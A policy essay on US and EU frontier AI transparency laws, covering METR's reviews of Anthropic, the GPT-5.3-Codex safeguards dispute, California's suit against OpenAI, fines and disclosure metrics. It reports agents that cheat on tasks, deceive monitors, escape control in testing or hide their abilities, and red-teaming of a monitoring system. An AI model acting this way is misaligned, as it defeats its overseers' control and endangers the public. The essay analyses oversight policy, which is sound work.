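In May 2026 METR examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR took them into account in a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR still objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of it.

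That possibility had become the main question by the time Anthropic published its next risk report in August. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". It said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

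In a separate review of the August report, METR compared the public version with a private one and with other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The two figures measure different things over different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's report covered February to July and compared its research with what it would have been without AI. METR compared one period with another, and its doubling figure is for October. Anthropic might therefore have been right that AI hadn't doubled its speed by the summer and still have given readers too mild an impression. METR's verdict on the August report carries more weight than the comparison of figures, because METR had read the private version.

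Readers can't do the same. Mowshowitz relates that METR gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered the detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Under the agreement, METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. They did, and METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

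Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious because a faster race would worsen the danger METR was investigating. But a company with embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and only Anthropic decided what to remove.

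Other experts couldn't see the evidence, which matters because METR's own team disagreed about how to read it. Some of it was hard to interpret. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's overall pace had only about doubled, so either staff were exaggerating or most of the extra output didn't turn into better models.

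Without forcing anyone to publish secrets, a law could improve on this arrangement by guaranteeing evaluators the right to say whether their conclusions depend on anything the company removed. METR used that right to give a very different answer in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four companies. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of the two reports therefore know how much they have to take on trust in each.

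The law could also require that an official receive a copy of the full report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. But every extra copy adds a security risk, and attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believed the attackers got no sensitive information.

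### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that her team ran a test three times and published only the best result. She can report this without an access agreement and at no cost to the state, but she risks losing her job if she does.

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who makes a report to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

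A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This plainly includes an engineer who runs weapons tests. It probably doesn't include a saleswoman who learns that her company misled a bank about those tests, or a contractor who ran the tests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

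"Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. The saleswoman could use it if she thought the company had broken SB 53. The larger gap in protection is for employees who report conduct that is dangerous but legal, which may be common because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safety standards.

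Illinois also requires large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the differences between the Illinois law and those of the other states. An internal channel lets a company fix a problem quickly, but it also gives the company the first chance to hide it. Anonymity also offers less protection in a small team. If only five people saw a test result, their manager can probably guess who complained.

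Auditors could help check disclosures by interviewing staff in private. If one of twenty interviewees tells an auditor that a team discarded two bad results, she can ask for the logs and report what she finds in them without mentioning how she knew to look.

### Incident reports

The company that had the incident is usually the first to decide whether it must be reported. California defines reportable incidents so narrowly that even the break-in at Hugging Face didn't count.

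A developer also can't report what it doesn't notice. After the break-in, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

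The number of incidents a developer reports is a poor measure of safety because it also depends on how many the developer detects. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents and detects 5% of them, while another has 25 and detects 80%. The first reports 2 and the second reports 20. If journalists rank the companies by that number, the second has an incentive to monitor less. A reporting law should therefore set a minimum standard of monitoring and penalise developers that fail to report incidents, and officials should be careful about publishing rankings.

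In September, OpenAI promised to publish accounts of its models' misbehaviour "even when significance is uncertain", which goes further than the law requires, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. OpenAI could withdraw that promise if the disclosures harmed the company too much.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of an enforceable safety promise came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. OpenAI said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out, so as a precaution it turned on the associated safeguards, which it described as a way to disrupt people who tried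 to misuse the model.

The dispute was about a different set of safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework also calls for protection against the model itself when cybersecurity risk is high, in case it acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If it hadn't, it broke its own framework, which SB 53 had made binding.

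OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in the company's tests, and its internal experts agreed. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's system card to clarify what it meant.

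Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

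OpenAI handled two uncertainties about its model in opposite ways. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out. It couldn't measure autonomy definitively either, but it relied on tests and expert opinion and assumed the model lacked it. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the difference, such as stronger evidence on autonomy. Still, a framework that states what the developer will assume when a test is inconclusive would have settled much of the argument in advance.

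The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Nine months later the office sued OpenAI, but over other events and under older laws. The meaning of the disputed wording therefore remains unsettled, with OpenAI reading it one way and its critics another.

### Why enforceable promises tend to become vague

OpenAI would have been much safer from this complaint if it had promised less. The table shows three invented versions of a promise.

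| Promise | What an official has to prove |
|---|---|
| "We will apply appropriate safeguards to models with strong hacking abilities." | That no sensible reader would call the safeguards appropriate |
| "We will apply safeguards against deceptive behaviour to every model rated High in cybersecurity." | The rating, and that the safeguards were missing |
| "We will monitor every internal copy of such a model from its first day of use, and publish the start date." | Two dates |

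The third promise is the most useful to the public but the easiest to break, so a company's lawyers will prefer the first. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it. He considered this a very low standard, which made the alleged breach more embarrassing.

Developers can also change a promise before it falls due. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth safety level by the time it had a model at the third. It hadn't fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked and that its current policy defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth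 level. But the original promise had also included specific warning signs, which the policy lacked.

The policy was voluntary then, so fear of fines can't explain the change. Some revision is also healthy, because a company that wrote its plan in 2023 couldn't have known which tests would still work in 2025. SB 53 permits revisions as long as the developer publishes the new version and the reasons for the changes within 30 days. A developer could therefore weaken its framework and release a model under the new terms in the same week.

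Larger fines alone would encourage more vagueness, since developers would risk a bigger penalty for every precise statement. A legislature that raises fines should also set minimum contents for the framework, such as a numerical threshold for each danger and a rule for inconclusive tests. It could require 60 days to pass before any weakening of the framework takes effect, which would give critics time to object before the next release. It could also tell courts to read ambiguous wording as an informed outsider would have read it before the dispute, so that vagueness protects the developer much less.

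### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he brought two claims. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which means harming a community or a considerable number of people.

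Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes his allegation that the company instead developed and tested dangerous models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive monitors. He also accuses OpenAI of poor security, obstructing his investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

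OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

The comparison is rough because the two counts may use different definitions, and OpenAI may have published more cases in the following month. IBTimes UK also stresses that the 80 are not confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, the state learned about several times as many events through an investigation as the public did. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites Bonta's office as saying that OpenAI still hasn't answered some of the state's detailed questions.

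OpenAI pointed to the same problem at other laboratories. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

General consumer law has some advantages over SB 53 here. Bonta doesn't have to show that an event met the definition of a critical safety incident, and he can ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. States without a frontier AI law can use the same approach. In June, Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In August, Alabama issued a subpoena over the break-in (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches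 Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

The main limit of deception law is that a claim must be based on something the company said. A company that fears such claims can stop making safety promises in its advertising and blog posts. A disclosure law still requires it to publish some information, so the two kinds of law work better together than either alone.

### How much a fine matters

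The table compares SB 53's maximum fine for one violation with the other laws' maximums, both for a developer just large enough to face the fine and for a hypothetical one with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Maximum penalty | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | 0.2%, or about 18 hours of revenue | 0.002%, or about 10 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations: $3 million | 0.6%, or about two days | 0.006%, or about half an hour |
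| EU: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3%, or 11 days | 3%, or 11 days |

SB 53 doesn't say whether a developer that ignores its own framework for 100 days has committed one violation or 100, which could greatly change the total penalty.

Suppose the larger developer could avoid a delay that would cost it $100 million by skipping a safeguard it had promised, with a 50% chance of being caught. The expected fine for one violation is $500,000, which is too small to deter it. The developer would keep its promise only if being caught cost it at least $200 million in total, or 0.4% of its yearly revenue. Losing a few large customers could easily cost it that much.

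For a developer of this size, the fine matters mostly because it officially establishes a breach. National Law Review advises business customers to write contracts that require AI suppliers to certify that they comply with the state laws. If a bank has such a clause, a ruling that costs the developer $1 million could also let the bank cancel a $50 million contract.

Reputational damage adds most to a penalty when the breach is easy to understand and customers can switch to a competitor. It adds little if the only people in danger aren't customers, or if every competitor has the same problem, which OpenAI says is true of runaway agents.

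Liability for misleading statements can exceed the maximum fine under SB 53, depending on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two OpenAI entities he named, the total would be $400,000, less than half of that maximum. But a court can count misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the company had made so many deceptive communications. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be worth more than the penalties.

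Private lawsuits could add to a developer's costs when the victims know who harmed them and the developer can afford to pay. A hacked company may be able to prove both. But the family of someone killed by an engineered virus may never learn which model helped to make it, so an earlier fine for a missing safeguard, even a small one, may be the only penalty the developer pays.

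## Measuring whether a disclosure duty works, and at what cost

Counting penalties is a poor way to judge a disclosure law, because a developer that has never been fined may be keeping its promises or may have made no promises that anyone could catch it breaking. An evaluator has to measure four things separately, because a good result on one can hide a failure on the next.

| Question | What to count | How a good result can mislead |
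|---|---|---|
| Do the documents appear? | Frameworks, reports and incident filings completed on time | Every document may be punctual and too vague to check |
| Are they informative and true? | Results with enough detail to repeat; statements that match the developer's logs | Accurate documents may go unread |
| Does anyone act on them? | Releases delayed, safeguards added, questions from officials, contracts changed | People may act on a number that has little to do with danger |
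| Does harm fall? | Incidents and near misses, at a fixed standard of monitoring | Harm may fall for other reasons, or developers may notice less of it |

Harm matters most, but catastrophic harm is too rare to measure directly. Suppose a law halved the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which would be a major success. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be 90% with the law and 82% without it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had worked, so evaluators have to rely mostly on near misses and on the other three questions.

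### Counting what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to count disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its risk thresholds or the energy it used in training. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40.

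The scores behind that fall are not directly comparable, because the indicators and the companies both changed. The researchers kept only 9 indicators as they were, wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, making several of them stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joined the index, and only 7 companies submitted reports on themselves, down from 14 in 2024. Companies that submit reports tend to score considerably higher.

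The earlier rise from 37 to 58 had a similar problem. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports instead of searching for public information themselves, and much of the improvement came from what companies put in those reports.

Some of the later decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Counting such reversals item by item for the same companies would measure the trend better than comparing averages.

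There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition yet. The 2025 scores describe models from before California's law took effect, so they could serve as a baseline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency. A mandate that works should shrink those differences on the subjects it covers.

However, the overall score might barely change, because only 10 of the index's 100 indicators are in its sections on a model's risks and built-in safeguards. Much of the rest covers topics such as training data and water use. IBM's score of 95 also doesn't mean that its models are the safest, since a company gets the same point for publishing a bad test result as a good one.

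### Grading the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded what developers' safety frameworks commit them to. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on whether the developer had defined the most risk it would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

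Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%. That is three times the median, so developers could improve a lot just by copying one another.

The grades are based on what developers promise rather than what they do. A developer can score well by promising internal audits that it never carries out, while one that is careful but doesn't put its practices in writing scores badly. Stelling and colleagues also assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they had to use some judgment in scoring.

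The grades will be harder to interpret now that the threat of fines gives developers a reason to be vague. If grades fall after January 2026, it could be because developers have become less careful or because more cautious lawyers have made their disclosures vaguer.

### Three gaps between a disclosure rule and its purpose

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies rules, including California's AB 2013, that make developers describe their training data. It identifies three places where such rules fail, and each is a useful point at which to test SB 53.

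The "specification gap" is the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and what it requires. For example, AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its datasets include personal information, but it doesn't give someone who wants to know whether the developer used her blog a way to search the data.

SB 53 has a similar gap. It is meant to expose catastrophic risks, but it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly. The gap is wider for incidents, which the act defines so narrowly that the legal research group LawAI doubted whether it covered even the break-in at Hugging Face.

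The analogy with rules on training data is weaker here because SB 53 has the easier task. Those rules are meant to serve privacy, copyright and data quality at once, and each requires different information. SB 53 has one main aim, and developers already have most of the missing facts on file. The legislature could require them to disclose much of this information by rewriting a few definitions.

The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what the rule requires and what anyone enforces. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet federal agencies stopped checking labels this way. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it, whereas SB 53 makes the attorney general responsible for enforcement and sets a penalty.

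SB 53's heavier duties fall on so few developers that a small office could read every filing, whereas food regulators face hundreds of thousands of claims. This makes SB 53 easier than food labelling to enforce when documents are missing. It is harder to enforce when documents are wrong, because there is no standard method for finding out whether a model would deceive its developer, as there is for measuring vitamin C in a laboratory.

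Companies can disclose more without behaving better, a problem called the "impact gap". After US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly rate every new model as high-risk, or report so many trivial faults that officials miss a serious one.

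Shen and colleagues also worry that consumers can't switch to a better product if every developer trains on much the same internet data. This matters less for SB 53, since switching does little about catastrophic risk. An official can order an investigation even if every product on the market has the same fault. The measure should therefore be how officials respond, such as how many filings led to a question and how many questions led to a change.

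### What has changed since January 2026

Developers have published many frameworks and system cards in 2026, but they also did so before SB 53. The clearest sign of the law's influence is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that the framework's section on revisions follows the act's wording almost exactly. Anthropic's list of changes describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the list against the texts.

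Zhu's main subject was how developers reword their promises. Zhu split each framework into individual commitments, matched them with the next version, and checked whether the developer's own account of the revision mentioned each important change. Eight revisions by six developers came with an account. Of the 392 important changes in them:

- The account identified 36% clearly enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction.
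- It mentioned 34% only in general terms, such as by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive.
- It didn't mention the other 30% at all.

Google DeepMind set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. It dropped the figure and the dates in a later version, while saying in the announcement of that version that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

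Across all twelve revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to a little under half. Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Their accounts of the changes failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

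SB 53 doesn't appear to have made revisions easier to follow. In accounts of the three revisions completed before January 2026, 60% of the changes went unidentified, compared with 67% for the five completed afterwards. With so few revisions, the increase could easily be chance, and Zhu draws no conclusion about cause. The coding also needs a human check, because Anthropic's Claude models did much of it, nobody except Zhu coded the changes independently of them, and two of the eight revisions were Anthropic's.

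xAI published no account of its four revisions, including one between December 2025 and June 2026 with 44 important changes. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for a "material" modification, but it doesn't define the word, so it isn't certain that xAI had to.

Zhu proposes making developers list each important change to a promise and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. This would take very little work, since a developer already has the old and new versions. It would also help auditors, who might otherwise check a developer against a promise it had quietly weakened.

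Developers have delayed some models as well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August after the model reached a critical safety threshold, and dropped a planned release the following month. A safety framework is supposed to lead to such decisions, but OpenAI had one before SB 53 and had just been through the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's decision memos might show whether the law made any difference.

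Nobody outside the state government can yet count the incident reports made under SB 53, because California hasn't published its first yearly summary. The details of the break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI and from investigators it had given access. According to the news site Mission Local, those investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

Even a published count may be hard to interpret, because definitions can stay unsettled for a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Until there is one, a count may rise only because companies have started to read the term more broadly.

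### Finding a fair comparison

Comparing 2025 with 2026 can't isolate the effect of SB 53, because models also became much more capable, the EU's power to fine developers began in August, and the break-in frightened people. Comparing California with other states doesn't help, because a developer usually publishes one system card for the whole world. Too few developers are near the $500 million threshold to compare those just above it with those just below.

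A more promising method is to compare subjects within the same developers' documents. SB 53 covers weapons but not self-harm. Suppose an evaluator looks for ten items in each test report, such as the number of attempts and the threshold for action, and finds these averages:

| Subject | Before the law | After the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (covered) | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 |
| Self-harm (not covered) | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 |

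If the reports on weapons would otherwise have improved as much as those on self-harm, the law added about one item rather than three. But lawsuits over teenagers' deaths may have pushed developers to say more about self-harm, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. The Los Angeles restaurant study went wrong in a similar way, because the places it used for comparison had a different history of disease.

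Checking whether disclosures have become more accurate is easier, if someone starts before the rules change. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so in 2027 an official with access to developers' logs could compare 50 randomly chosen published test results with them. If 5 don't match, the error rate among all published results is probably between 4% and 21%. Repeating the check in 2029 would reveal a large improvement but not a small one. It wouldn't prove that the audits caused the improvement, but it would be much better evidence than a count of completed audits.

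### What compliance costs

No developer seems to have published its costs of complying with SB 53. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists the work the act creates for a company's lawyers. They have to decide when the company has "discovered" an incident (the act doesn't define "discovered"), work out which uses count as deployment, tell covered employees about their rights, and track filing dates. Some of this work is done only once, but the company must review its framework every year and produce a report for each new model.

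Suppose compliance takes 20 full-time staff at $400,000 each, or $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.016% for one with revenue of $50 billion. If five developers each spent that much, the total would be $40 million a year. The law would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 4 percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.04 points. These figures are invented and leave out deaths, but they suggest that staff time is a weak objection to the law for anyone who takes the larger disasters seriously.

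The thresholds spare most small companies. The Illinois law, which uses the same thresholds, probably covers only a handful of developers today, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A start-up that only uses another company's model has no disclosure duties. For a small developer that trains its own frontier model, the short transparency report is a minor expense compared with the roughly $56 million it would have spent on computing to reach the threshold, at $2 per chip-hour.

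This could change as the thresholds age. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's threshold model in four years with an eighth of the computing power, and the law wouldn't apply to it. Meanwhile, cheaper computing would bring more companies over the threshold, and the law could needlessly burden those whose models were no longer unusually capable.

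Reason Foundation also worries that reporting will turn into box-ticking, with developers filing a summary of internal risks every three months even when nothing has changed. The act partly addresses this by letting a developer choose "another reasonable schedule", according to the text Cal OES quotes. Box-ticking seems more likely when nobody replies, because the staff who write the summaries learn that the contents don't matter. Officials could check for it by comparing each summary with the previous one. If the model has changed a lot but the text has hardly changed, someone is probably copying the old summary.

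False reassurance is harder to detect. A bank that hears a developer "complies with SB 53" may run fewer tests of its own, although the act sets no minimum level of safety. Researchers could test for this by showing a compliance notice to half of a group of corporate buyers, chosen at random, and asking all of them which checks they would run. If those who saw the notice planned fewer checks, the law would need to state more clearly what compliance means or set a higher standard for it.

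### Narrow rules or stronger ones

Supporters of narrow rules argue that nobody knows enough yet to write detailed ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Ziosi calls the problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. A statute that fixed particular tests in 2025 would already need rewriting, because new models have solved some of evaluators' hardest tasks.

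Reason Foundation adds that complying with definitions that vary by state would be costly, though New York, one of its examples, has since adopted California's thresholds.

Critics reply that a developer can publish a weak plan, follow it and endanger people without breaking the law. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to set minimum standards for published frameworks and to have independent bodies check that developers meet them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* goes further and calls for mandatory vetting before release, but concedes that CAISI, the federal centre that would do the vetting, is understaffed.

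California is moving in the critics' direction. Newsom has signed SB 813, on independent verification bodies, and AB 1405, on the register of AI auditors. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the recommendations he released in November would also have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and allow officials to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. Even OpenAI asked the state in August to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

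The critics are clearly right about incident reporting. A law meant to produce evidence should at least have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Widening the definition of a reportable incident doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model may be.

Setting a maximum level of danger is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control or AI that improves itself, and a legal pass mark on a poor test would encourage developers to train their models to pass it. But a state can set minimum standards that don't depend on a score. It could require developers to monitor their agents during testing, set each threshold before running the test, and prove in a drill that they can shut a model down within minutes.
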